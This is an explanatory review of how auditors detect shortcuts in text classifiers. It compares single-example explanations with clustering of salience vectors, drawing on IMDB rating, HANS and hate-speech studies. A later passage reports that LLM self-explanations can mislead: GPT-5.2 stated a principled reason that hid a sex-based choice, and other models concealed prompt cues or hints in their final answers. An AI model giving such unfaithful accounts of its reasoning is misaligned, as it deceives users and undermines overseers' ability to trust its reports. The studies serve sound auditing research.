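An explanation of one output can identify a cause specific enough to test. If it attributes a toxicity score to "ck", an auditor can remove those letters and check in seconds whether the score drops. Low accuracy on a slice doesn't provide such a testable cause. To test their guess about country names, Wang's team would have had to go back to individual articles and edit them.

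People affected by a decision also need an explanation of their own case, which Koh and Liang mention as one reason to study individual predictions. If a moderation system hides the "ck" comment, telling the commenter that the system reacted to the letters "ck" explains the decision and gives them something to contest. Telling them that the system is 93% accurate, or that it does badly on some group of comments, doesn't explain it. But a salience map alone doesn't justify blaming the letters, so the operator should first check that the score falls without them.

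The third advantage is that an auditor can begin with one complaint or one strange answer, before anyone has collected and labelled a test set. How far this goes depends on the method:

| Method | What the auditor needs besides the example |
|---|---|
| LIME | The model's outputs for edited inputs |
| Integrated gradients | Access to the model's gradients, and a baseline |
| Nearest neighbours by salience, as Ebert and colleagues used them | Gradients and a labelled training set |
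| Influence functions | The model's weights and its labelled training set |
| Attribution graph of internal features | The model's weights and a trained substitute |
| CAGE | Output probabilities or gradients, depending on how it scores influence |

The two methods that trace an output back to the training data are the hardest for an outside auditor to use, since outside auditors often have no access to that data. LIME requires the least access. An auditor who has only a hypothesis about the invented citation can still investigate it by asking the model for papers by 50 other well-known people and checking the answers by hand, which creates a small labelled dataset.

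## How do the two approaches compare on the same shortcut?

Researchers have tried both approaches on a real shortcut in IMDB, a dataset of 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative. Some reviewers state a rating such as "3 / 10", which reveals the label, so a classifier can get these reviews right while ignoring the rest of the text. This is a shortcut only if the task is to judge the prose, as Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues assume in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021). A classifier that relies on ratings could misclassify a review such as "My brother gave it 3/10, but I loved it".

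### How the shortcut came to light

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to rewrite about 2,500 IMDB reviews, changing only what was needed to make the opposite label apply. The researchers then identified eight common kinds of edit, including changing the rating. One worker changed the "worst" scene to the "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8.

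Bastings and colleagues cite this study as evidence that BERT classifiers rely on ratings, but the list of edits only shows what people changed, which doesn't establish what a model used. A worker has to change the rating whether or not any model uses it, because otherwise the rating would contradict the rest of the new review.

*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) provides the evidence about a model. Its method, MiCE, searches for a small counterfactual edit that changes a classifier's answer. It masks the words the classifier is most sensitive to, and a second language model fills the gaps with text that suits the opposite label. MiCE repeats this with different amounts of masking to keep the edit small.

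Ross's team applied it to a classifier built on RoBERTa-large that got 95.9% of IMDB reviews right. One review praised a film's acting and characters and ended with "7/10". Changing that to "4/10" alone made the classifier label the review negative.

After reading such edits by hand, the researchers suspected that the classifier relied heavily on ratings. To check, they took 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review's words and compared how often MiCE removed or inserted each token with how often that token occurs in the reviews. When the target was "negative", the five tokens removed most often relative to their frequency included "10/10", "8/10", "7/10" and "9". When the target was "positive", the top five included "4/10" and "4".

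This bottom-up analysis ended with a count over many examples. The 902 edits came from a sample of 5,000 reviews, and the researchers kept only the smallest edits because they were looking for simple shortcuts. The count therefore shows that ratings matter in reviews whose predicted label a tiny edit can flip, but not how many reviews the classifier labels based on the rating. The analysis was also slow, since at about 15 seconds per edit, 5,000 reviews take roughly 21 hours.

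### Clustering 2,500 reviews

Ebert and colleagues looked for the same shortcut top-down. They sampled 2,500 test reviews that their BERT classifier had called negative and sorted the salience vectors into five clusters. The largest cluster held 71% of the reviews, and its top words were "terrible", "horrible" and "boring". Three others had similar top words. The remaining cluster held 5% of the reviews, and its top tokens were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", so an auditor could spot it by reading five short lists.

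To measure how good this cluster was, the team wrote search patterns for phrases such as "3 out of 10" and "give it a 4". The patterns matched at least 12% of all IMDB reviews and 245 of the 2,500 in the sample. The table shows the cluster with the highest precision for each kind of vector.

| Vector | Precision, 5 clusters | Recall, 5 clusters | Precision, 20 clusters | Recall, 20 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
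| Salience, vocabulary | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| Salience, embedding | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| CLS encoding | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Average embedding | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| PMI-weighted words | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Picking reviews at random would give a precision of 0.10, so the CLS encoding's 0.12 with five clusters is close to useless. With 20 clusters it reached 0.94, so the encoding does contain some information about the ratings. But an auditor who doesn't know about the shortcut has no reason to prefer 20 clusters to five. The vocabulary version of the salience vectors gave nearly the same result with both numbers of clusters.

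About 120 of the 245 reviews with a rating ended up in other clusters. Ebert's team found that most of them had no digit, or only one, among their five most salient tokens, and that they were spread randomly over the other four clusters. There are several possible reasons:

- **The classifier may not have needed the rating.** A review that calls a film terrible and boring is negative with or without "3/10" at the end. If so, the cluster missed nothing, because recall here counts reviews that contain a rating, not reviews in which the classifier used it.
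- **The salience method may have overlooked it.** Bastings and colleagues planted two-token shortcuts in IMDB reviews and checked how many of the planted tokens were among the two most salient. For the gradient method that Ebert's team used, the share was 87% or 96%, depending on the type of shortcut. Errors of that size wouldn't account for half the reviews, although real ratings may be harder to pick up than planted tokens.
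- **There may have been no digit to highlight.** The search patterns also match ratings in words, such as "four stars". And the classifier read at most 500 tokens, so it may never have seen a rating at the end of a long review.

Ebert and colleagues conclude that real patterns are subtler than the one they planted in SST2, where the clusters captured every case. They also repeated the analysis on reviews the classifier had labeled positive and found the same pattern with ratings from 7 to 10.

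### Explaining one review at a time

Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a classifier on 5,000 IMDB reviews and tested it on 100 others, all of which contained a rating. They first edited the reviews and confirmed that the classifier used the ratings. Deleting the rating changed 9% of the predictions. Subtracting it from 10, so that a 9 became a 1, changed 34%. Giving every positive review a 1 and every negative review a 10 changed 38%.

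The classifier clearly used the ratings, but in 62% of the reviews its answer stayed the same even with a flatly contradictory rating. This makes it more plausible that the prose determined the answer in many of the reviews missing from Ebert's cluster, although the two teams trained different classifiers.

The team then counted how often an explanation of a single review would have pointed to the rating. A method counted as successful if its top five tokens included a number from 1 to 10. Integrated gradients, which credits each token with part of the change in the output from a neutral baseline, succeeded 78% of the time. A plain gradient succeeded 64% of the time, and randomly chosen tokens 1.7%.

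Pezeshkpour's team also proposed combining salience maps with influence functions in what they call training-feature attribution, which looks for the words that mattered in the training examples behind a prediction. It works as follows:

1. Take one test review and the model's prediction for it.
2. Rank the training reviews by their influence on that prediction, or simply by how similar they are to the test review.
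3. Find the important words in the training reviews. One way is to compute a salience map for each. Another is to fit a logistic regression that tells the highest-ranked reviews from the lowest-ranked ones by their words, and to take the words with the largest coefficients.
4. Pool the important words from the top and bottom 10% of the ranking, and list the five that occur most often.

For a test review that contains "great movie, 6/10", the influential training reviews might include one with "Rating 8/10". The auditor can then see from the list that both reviews contain a numeric rating.

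The table shows hit rates on IMDB and on HANS, the test set for word overlap between premise and hypothesis. On HANS, a hit means that the top token in the training example occurs in both of the example's sentences.

| Method | IMDB | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Plain gradient on the test review | 64% | – |
| Integrated gradients on the test review | 78% | – |
| Similarity + plain gradient | 84% | 71.6% |
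| Similarity + integrated gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Similarity + logistic regression | 99% | – |
| Influence + plain gradient | 98% | 37.9% |
| Influence + integrated gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| Influence + logistic regression | 48% | – |

The 99% score is the best of six variants, and two of the six did worse than integrated gradients used without training data. The variant that did best on HANS was the second worst on IMDB. An auditor who doesn't yet know the shortcut can't tell which variant to trust, so the range from 48% to 99% matters as much as the top score.

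### Word overlap, hate speech and yes/no questions

On HANS, training data can add to what a salience map shows. Every word in a HANS hypothesis is also in the premise, so any hypothesis word the map highlights will be a shared one, whatever the model relied on. Ordinary training examples also contain words that don't overlap, so if the highlights in them fall mainly on shared words, that is some evidence that overlap mattered. The researchers looked at test pairs that the model had wrongly called entailment, such as "The banker is in a tall building" and "the banker is tall". One influential training pair was "The red oak tree" and "Red oak yeah".

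Pezeshkpour's team already knew about ratings and word overlap. On two other tasks they looked for patterns that nobody had reported.

One dataset contained tweets classed as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. Earlier work had found that hate speech detectors tend to give higher toxicity scores to posts in African American Vernacular English. The researchers could not identify any pattern by reading the influential training tweets. When they pooled the results of training-feature attribution over all misclassified tweets and left out known hate words, the top tokens were "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". Pooled salience maps of the misclassified tweets themselves gave mostly punctuation and function words.

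Masking a random token changed 1.8% of the predictions. Masking "!" changed 7.6%, "@" 10.5% and "white" 33.3%. The punctuation results are good evidence of a shortcut, because an exclamation mark doesn't make a tweet hateful. The result for "white" is less clear, since "white trash" is an insult and masking half of it may change the correct label. These results don't explain why posts in African American Vernacular English get higher scores. To explain that, one would have to show that these tokens are more common in those posts.

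The other dataset was BoolQ, where a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a yes/no question about it. When the model answered a question wrongly, the most influential training examples often had the same form as that question. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", one was "Is thai basil the same as sweet basil?". The researchers then reworded all test questions of this form. Changing them to "Is X and Y the same?" keeps the correct answer the same, but 10% of the predictions changed. Changing them to "Is X different from Y?" reverses the correct answer, so every prediction should have changed, but only 23% did.

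The model evidently doesn't answer these questions based on their meaning, but the test doesn't show that it relies on the phrase "the same as". A model that mostly ignored the question and answered from the passage would also give the same answer whether the question said "same" or "different".

### Why integrated gradients did well in one test and badly in the other

Integrated gradients found the rating in 78% of individual reviews. But when Ebert and colleagues clustered vectors based on integrated gradients, the best cluster had a precision of 13% and a recall of 16%, little better than chance.

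| | Ebert and colleagues | Pezeshkpour and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews examined | 2,500, all classified as negative | 100 |
| Reviews with a rating | 245 | 100 |
| What counts as success | Reviews with a rating share a cluster with few others | A number from 1 to 10 is among the top five tokens |
| Plain gradient | 98% precision, 50% recall | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 13% precision, 16% recall | 78% |

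The two tests measure different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Suppose the five most salient tokens of a review are "awful" (0.9), "waste" (0.4), "boring" (0.3), "3" (0.2) and "10" (0.2). This is a hit in the single-review test. In the clustering test, k-means would most likely group the review with others that call a film awful, because the two digits account for only 7% of the vector's squared length. A cluster of ratings forms only if the rating has most of the weight in many reviews.

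Integrated gradients often fails to rank shortcut tokens highest on BERT. Bastings and colleagues tested several configurations on IMDB reviews with planted shortcuts. When a single token decided the label, the method ranked it first in 21% to 99% of cases, depending mainly on the baseline and on whether the method explained the model's raw score or its probability. When two tokens decided the label, 14% to 64% of those tokens ranked in the top two. A rating such as "3 out of 10" is closer to the two-token case, because "3" means little without "out of 10".

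The methods also rank differently in the two tests, with the plain gradient far ahead in one and behind in the other. This is likely because the teams combined the slopes for each token into one weight in different ways. Ebert's formula squares the slopes, while Pezeshkpour's team averaged them, which lets positive and negative slopes cancel. On BERT, Bastings and colleagues found the planted single token in IMDB reviews 99% of the time with squaring and about 40% with averaging. They blame averaging for poor results that Pezeshkpour's team had on SST2, but that criticism doesn't cover the IMDB test. Nobody seems to have run both tests with matching settings, so the size of each effect is unknown.

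The single-review test also had an advantage because all 100 of its reviews contained a rating. An auditor who doesn't know about the shortcut would draw reviews at random. If 12% of those reviews contain a rating and integrated gradients highlights it in 78% of them, about one map in 11 would show the shortcut, which is often enough to notice. For a shortcut that affects 1% of reviews, one map in 128 would show it at the same highlighting rate.

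Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest challenge for their approach is putting together a useful set of test examples. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) similarly reports that explanations often reveal a misleading signal that someone already suspects, but are less effective at revealing an unexpected one. Ebert's team didn't need to select reviews with ratings, but they too were studying a dataset whose shortcut Ross's team had already reported.

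### What nine graduate students found

Hit rates assume that a person who sees a digit in a list will understand what it means. Pezeshkpour's team tested this with nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. The researchers planted new shortcuts in the IMDB training data:

- In positive reviews, they inserted one of six neutral adjectives before a noun phrase.
- They replaced the names in positive reviews with one of six common first names.
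- They arranged the pronouns so that male ones went with positive reviews and female ones with negative reviews.

In the test reviews, these words no longer predicted the label. Each student did three tasks, each with a different kind of explanation and a different kind of planted word. In each task, the student saw ten reviews that the classifier had got wrong and had to name the words behind the errors and the label associated with those words. Students could also type in their own text to see what the classifier predicted.

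| Explanation shown | Planted words identified | Texts tried | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted tokens in the test review (integrated gradients) | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Influential training reviews with highlighted tokens (plain gradient) | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students who saw only the influential training reviews gave up early. Film reviews are long, and nothing showed the students which part of each one to look at. Adding highlights to those reviews gave the best result, but the students still missed more than half of the planted words. With only nine people per condition, the gap between 31.6% and 47.0% could be partly luck. The students who did best also tried the most texts of their own, so some of their success may have come from experimenting with the classifier.

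The study had no clustering condition, so it can't show whether the students would have done better with a few word lists like those from Ebert's clusters. The students also knew that a shortcut existed and that it consisted of specific words, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

No later study appears to compare the two approaches directly. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested two slice discovery tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, against a naive baseline. Its participants described groups of images, and the researchers checked whether the model did worse on images that fit each description. In *HiBug2* (2025), four practitioners compared a slice discovery tool with its predecessor, also on images. Neither study describes a condition in which people worked from explanations of single examples.

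Work on single texts doesn't compare its methods with clustering. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025), for example, traces a classifier's decision to individual attention heads and then to words, and compares the resulting word scores with those of existing salience methods. For LLMs, Rai and colleagues compared their clusters with random groups, which shows whether clustering helps but not whether an auditor would learn more from it than from studying a few prompts closely. A direct test would give two groups of auditors, one using each approach, the same model, hidden shortcut and amount of time, and then check their descriptions of the shortcut on new examples.

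## Which failure patterns does a single explanation miss?

An explanation of one example can only reveal a pattern that the example contains. If a share $q$ of all examples carries a pattern and an auditor draws $n$ examples at random, the probability that none of them carries it is

$$(1-q)^n$$

Ebert and colleagues clustered a sample of 2,500 film reviews, 9.8% of which contained a rating. Twenty random reviews from that sample would include no rating about 13% of the time. A pattern found in 1% of examples, roughly the share of "redirect talk:" comments in the toxicity data, would be missing from 50 random examples about 60% of the time.

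It is also easy to dismiss something odd that turns up only once. An auditor who needs to see a pattern twice before suspecting it has to read far more:

| Share with the pattern | Examples read | Chance of seeing none | Chance of seeing at most one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8% | 20 | 12.7% | 40.3% |
| 1% | 50 | 60.5% | 91.1% |
| 1% | 300 | 4.9% | 19.8% |

A pattern that is rare in the training data can still cause many errors. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens planted actors' names in film reviews so that one name always appeared in positive reviews and another in negative ones. With names planted in only 0.3% of the training reviews, inserting the "negative" actor into positive test reviews lowered GPT-2's accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. If 0.3% of an auditor's reviews contained such a name, an auditor who read 50 at random would have an 86% chance of seeing none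 that did.

Reading only the model's errors improves the odds for patterns that cause errors, though not for shortcuts behind right answers.

### One sighting does not make a pattern

An auditor who does find something in one explanation still doesn't know how general it is. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives an example from a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, using SHAP, a salience method based on Shapley values. In one correctly classified sentence, "memorable" got the highest weight, 0.48, and "for" got −0.02. That sentence alone isn't enough to conclude that the model generally gives strongly positive words a lot of weight and ignores function words.

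To test this impression, they turned it into a rule that any word with a higher sentiment score in the dataset than "memorable" should have a weight between 0.48 and 1. The rule applied to 1.6% of the words in the data and was right for only 3.1% of those. To be right 90% of the time, the range had to start at −0.01, from which an auditor learns little more than that positive words rarely count against a positive label. The rule that function words should have a weight between −0.05 and 0.05 was right 64% of the time.

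The rule fails partly because it was based on "memorable", which was picked for having the highest weight in its sentence and so probably had an unusually high weight. In a sentence with several positive words, each may get a smaller weight. The rule would therefore fail even if the explanation of the original sentence were entirely correct.

### Overlap, order and absence

Some patterns stay hidden even when the auditor has the right example and a faithful salience map.

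The best-documented case is word overlap between two texts, which no single highlighted word can show. It matters on ordinary data as well as on HANS. Of the ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested on MultiNLI, the three with the largest effects measured how many words the premise and the hypothesis share. Rewriting examples to remove the overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 percentage points on average, and the effect held for both BERT and RoBERTa. Another pattern, the length of the hypothesis, was associated with the "neutral" label, and no single token can show that either.

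A single explanation can also miss a pattern that depends on word order. Suppose a model labels a text negative if token A comes before token B, and positive if B comes first. A perfect saliency map highlights A and B in both cases. The auditor learns which tokens matter but has to compare several examples to work out that their order decides the label.

The last kind of pattern depends on something that is not in the input at all. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied this in image classifiers. A model can recognise an Irish setter partly because the picture lacks the snout of another breed, such as a Sussex spaniel. They say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept lowers its activation:

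$$f([x, C=1]) < f([x, C=0])$$

Here $x$ is the rest of the input, and $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise. A network can do this with a negative connection from the neurons that detect the concept, plus some other source of activation. A heatmap of the setter picture cannot highlight a spaniel's snout, because the picture doesn't contain one.

Their remedy is to explain the score for "Irish setter" on pictures of other dogs. If spaniel snouts get negative weights, the model may be using their absence as evidence for a setter. They tested the method on a small network they had built by hand to respond to rightward motion only when there was no leftward motion. Standard heatmaps missed the condition about leftward motion, but the new ones showed it.

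The same idea should work for text. To find out whether a sentiment classifier calls reviews positive because they contain no complaint, an auditor could explain the "positive" score on negative reviews. But this requires a salience method with signed weights and more examples than the one the auditor started with.

### Do the highlights land on the right words?

A real map may not be faithful, though. In the film review where one method gave "eastwood" the highest weight and two others gave it the lowest, Bastings and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, which gave the word a middling weight. A developer who suspects that the model links certain names to a label could not tell from these weights whether the review supports the suspicion.

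The method that ranked "eastwood" highest ignores sign, which may explain some of the disagreement. It would rank a word that strongly lowers the score first, while a signed method would rank the same word last. That would not explain the middling weight, and it doesn't help a developer who sees only one of the maps.

To find out which methods can be trusted, Bastings's team needed models whose reasons they knew. Their protocol has six steps:

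1. Choose a type of shortcut.
2. Copy some real examples, insert the shortcut's tokens and set each label to match. Add these to the training data, which grows by 20%. Also build a test set in which every example contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Check that the first model gets nearly everything right on the shortcut test set, while the second does no better than chance. In the experiments, the figures were at least 99.7% and 50%.
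5. Compute salience maps for the first model on that test set.
6. Count how often the planted tokens come out on top.

The fourth step shows that the first model uses the planted tokens and that nothing else in the texts predicts the label. The researchers tried three types of shortcut. With a single token, its presence determines the label. With a token in context, its presence determines the label only if another special token is also present, as in the shortcut that Ebert's team planted. With an ordered pair, the same two tokens always appear and their order determines the label.

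The main score is precision at $k$, where $k$ is the number of tokens in the shortcut:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap \mathrm{gt}_k(x)|}{k}$$

$D$ is the test set, $\mathrm{top}_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ highest-weighted tokens in example $x$, and $\mathrm{gt}_k(x)$ is the set of planted tokens. A method that always ranks one token of a pair first and the other fortieth scores 0.5. A second score, the mean rank, measures how far down the list an auditor must read to find all the planted tokens.

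The team applied this to BERT and to an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text word by word. The table gives precision on IMDB reviews. "Gradient × input" multiplies each token's gradient by its embedding. The integrated gradients rows use a baseline of mask tokens for BERT and unknown-word tokens for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 variants of each review.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
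|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient (squared slopes) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient × input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LSTM, gradient (squared slopes) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

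The gradient method is clearly the best choice for BERT but a poor one for the LSTM, where it typically finds only one token of a pair. On toxic comments, it found even a single planted token in the LSTM only 37% of the time. Success on an easy shortcut is also a poor predictor of success on a harder one. On the LSTM, gradient × input falls from 1.00 on the easy shortcut to 0.35 on the harder one.

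LIME's results also depend on its settings. With 100 variants per review instead of 3,000, its precision on BERT's ordered pairs was 0.44. LIME mostly did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word token than with BERT's mask token, probably because the classifier had not seen mask tokens while learning the task. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of methods that remove words. A model can misclassify the altered text even when the relevant words are still there, and the explanation then reflects the effect of the gaps on the model.

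These results cover two-way classification of English text, with one trained model per setting. The planted tokens were new to the vocabulary and fully determined the label, so real shortcuts may be harder to find. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* used a milder test, with real names and GPT-2. LIME and the paper's own method, which works through attention heads, both separated the planted actors from random names better than integrated gradients did. The best method for BERT is therefore not a safe default for other models.

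Even if a method scored 1.00, the auditor would still have to work out the rule behind the highlighted tokens. On short film reviews, the gradient method found both tokens of BERT's ordered pairs every time, but its map doesn't show that their order matters. Bastings's team chose shortcuts made of specific tokens partly because they doubted that people could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted texts.

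### How faithful are explanations of large language models?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tries to define "faithful" precisely. It treats an explanation as faithful only relative to a chosen set of interventions, such as masking a token. The explanation's scores must predict the effects of those interventions within some tolerance, and the interventions must produce inputs of a kind the model saw in training. The paper argues that gradient methods, which measure only tiny changes, fail the first condition and that methods that delete words fail the second.

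Models that generate text add another difficulty, because their earlier words are part of the input for the next one. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words before "noir" make an adjective likely, but its meaning comes from "black". An auditor investigating an invented fact in a summary can see most of the attribution weight on the summary's own words and wrongly conclude that the source document didn't matter.

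Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 factual questions. The model's own generated words got 29% of the total weight and the question got 25%. The rankings of the prompt's tokens also varied with whether Nguyen explained a token's raw score, its probability or the logarithm of its probability, even though all three concern the same token. The correlations between these rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62, and the top five tokens overlapped by roughly half.

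Integrated gradients also lost the property that its credits add up to the change in the output. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks. When the choice of blocks switches, the output jumps, and the gradient does not capture the jump. With 200 steps along the path, the median gap between the sum of the credits and the change in the output was 47% of that change. Holding the choice of blocks fixed reduced the gap to 17%.

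The rankings were still useful. For 91% of the outputs tested, deleting tokens in the ranked order changed the model's score faster than deleting them at random. Walker and Ewetz found that attribution graphs do better still on such tests. But a method that does well on deletion tests may not find shortcuts. Nguyen cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showing that methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing at that task.

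Explaining an output with internal features instead of words doesn't remove the problem. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the SHAP weights of 116 sparse autoencoder features with the effects of changing those features inside the model. The correlation between the weights and how much a feature mattered was about 0.26 to 0.28. The weights showed no reliable relation to whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

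LLMs can also explain themselves in words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such an explanation helps to predict what the model does on similar inputs, which is close to what an auditor wants to know. They gave 18 models short descriptions, for instance of a patient who may have heart disease, and asked for an answer and an explanation. Other LLMs then predicted the model's answer to a case that differed in one or two details, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

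$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, the score is 0.2. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations were also more helpful than those written by other models, including stronger ones. So self-explanations contain information about a model's behaviour, although even the best left about two thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of self-explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

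One of these misleading explanations came from GPT-5.2. In a traffic dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to go straight, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the four men died in both versions. An auditor would need the second case to notice this, because nothing in the first explanation indicates it.

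Other influences also go unmentioned. In experiments described in *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers added misleading cues to the worked examples in a prompt, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. The cues affected the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. An auditor who reads only the final answer can also miss influences that appear in the model's thinking. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), open-weight reasoning models acknowledged a hint in their thinking but not in their final answer in 55.4% of cases.

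### Looking for a shortcut nobody has mentioned

Most tests of explanations start from a shortcut that the researchers already know. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, tests explanations when the auditor doesn't know the shortcut. All its experiments use images: X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs.

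The researchers planted one of three signals in the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a stripe or a blurred background. A model counted as relying on the signal if adding it to images from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class. For a normal model, the share had to be below 10%. They then compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high.

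| Measure | Heatmaps compared | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Shortcut model on images with the signal, against an ideal map that marks only the signal | The method can confirm a shortcut the auditor suspects |
| Cause for concern | Shortcut model against normal model, on images without the signal | The auditor sees nothing unusual |
| False alarm | Normal model against shortcut model, on images with the signal | A sound model looks as if it used the signal |

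For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, three gradient-based methods, including integrated gradients, scored 0.65 to 0.67 for the known signal and 0.51 to 0.55 for false alarms. A fourth, guided backpropagation, had the best score for the known signal (0.81) but the worst for false alarms (0.68). The methods can therefore mark a visible tag that a model uses, but they also tend to mark a tag that the model ignores. For the blurred background, no method scored above 0.35 for the known signal in any of the three datasets.

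The cause-for-concern scores, 0.35 to 0.39 for the three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation, are harder to interpret. On the researchers' scale, 0.35 is weak similarity, so the heatmaps of the two models did differ. But an auditor usually has no normal copy of the model for comparison, and would have to recognise from the heatmaps alone that something was wrong.

Two other kinds of explanation had a similar limit. One measures how sensitive predictions of a class are to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, but the scores for other concepts did not reveal the shortcut. The other ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, and reveals the shortcut only if the auditor starts from an image that contains the signal.

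Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants looked at a dog-breed classifier and rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend it. Only one of the two groups knew about the possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told |
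|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

None of the explanations led people who hadn't been told about the shortcuts to reject the faulty model, and only concept scores led people who had been told to reject it. The explanations lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have made people more cautious. But people who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a 3, which suggests that they doubted both models rather than noticing the shortcuts.

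Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain the information even if people can't see it. They also criticised the three measures. In one check, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for the known signal, almost as high as the 1.000 for ideal heatmaps.

Their alternative replaces the person with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on explanations of 140 of these models, then tested whether it could tell from a single explanation if one of the other 60 used the signal. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would score 0.5. On two datasets of simple shapes, heatmaps scored 0.72 to 1.00, influential examples 0.68 to 0.89 and concepts 0.57 to 0.74. On one dataset, the classifier detected the shortcut from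 heatmaps at least 98% of the time even for images from unrelated classes that didn't contain the signal, where a person would see nothing unusual.

This is good evidence that the explanations contain traces of a shortcut. It is weaker evidence that an auditor could find an unknown one, because the classifier was trained on 70 models with the same shortcut it had to detect. An auditor who could build those models would already know what to suspect. The pictures were also much simpler than X-rays, and neither team tested text.

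### Is it enough for an explanation to suggest a hypothesis?

One defence of single explanations is that they only have to suggest a hypothesis for the auditor to test, so nobody should treat them as proof. The "Posting" shortcut in the newsgroup classifier was found this way. By this standard, it hardly matters that a map is noisy or that one example proves little.

The defence works well against false leads. If a heatmap wrongly marks a hospital tag, the auditor can remove the tag, see that the prediction stays the same and reject the lead. It doesn't work for patterns that never show up, because an auditor can't test a hypothesis they have no reason to consider. It also leaves the sampling problem unsolved, along with patterns of overlap, order and absence, which a heatmap reveals only indirectly, if at all.

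The image experiments also showed that explanations were better at confirming a visible signal that someone already suspected than at raising the suspicion, though the defence depends on their raising it. Adebayo's team therefore advise choosing an input that contains the suspected signal and explaining the class it is thought to favour. Text may be easier to audit, since a highlighted word is easier to name than a patch of an X-ray. People did find "Posting" and the letters "ck" by reading explanations, but those are published successes, and they don't show how often someone read a set of explanations and missed the shortcut.

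Finding no shortcut in a sample of explanations is weak evidence that the model doesn't use one. If a shortcut affects 5.8% of examples, a random sample of 50 has about a one in twenty chance of containing no affected examples. An auditor who reads the explanations for that sample would then miss the shortcut, even if the explanation of any affected example would have revealed it.

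## Which failure patterns do clusters and slices miss?

An auditor who groups 10,000 examples before reading any depends much less on luck than one who reads 50 at random. Grouping can still miss patterns, either because it only separates examples that differ in whatever the auditor compares or because most slice discovery methods only look for groups where the model does badly. It can also lead the auditor to see patterns that don't exist.

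### What the vectors leave out

Ebert and colleagues note that their salience vectors, which ignore where in the text a word occurs, can't reveal patterns of word order, token position or text length, or patterns in which only one part of the input matters.

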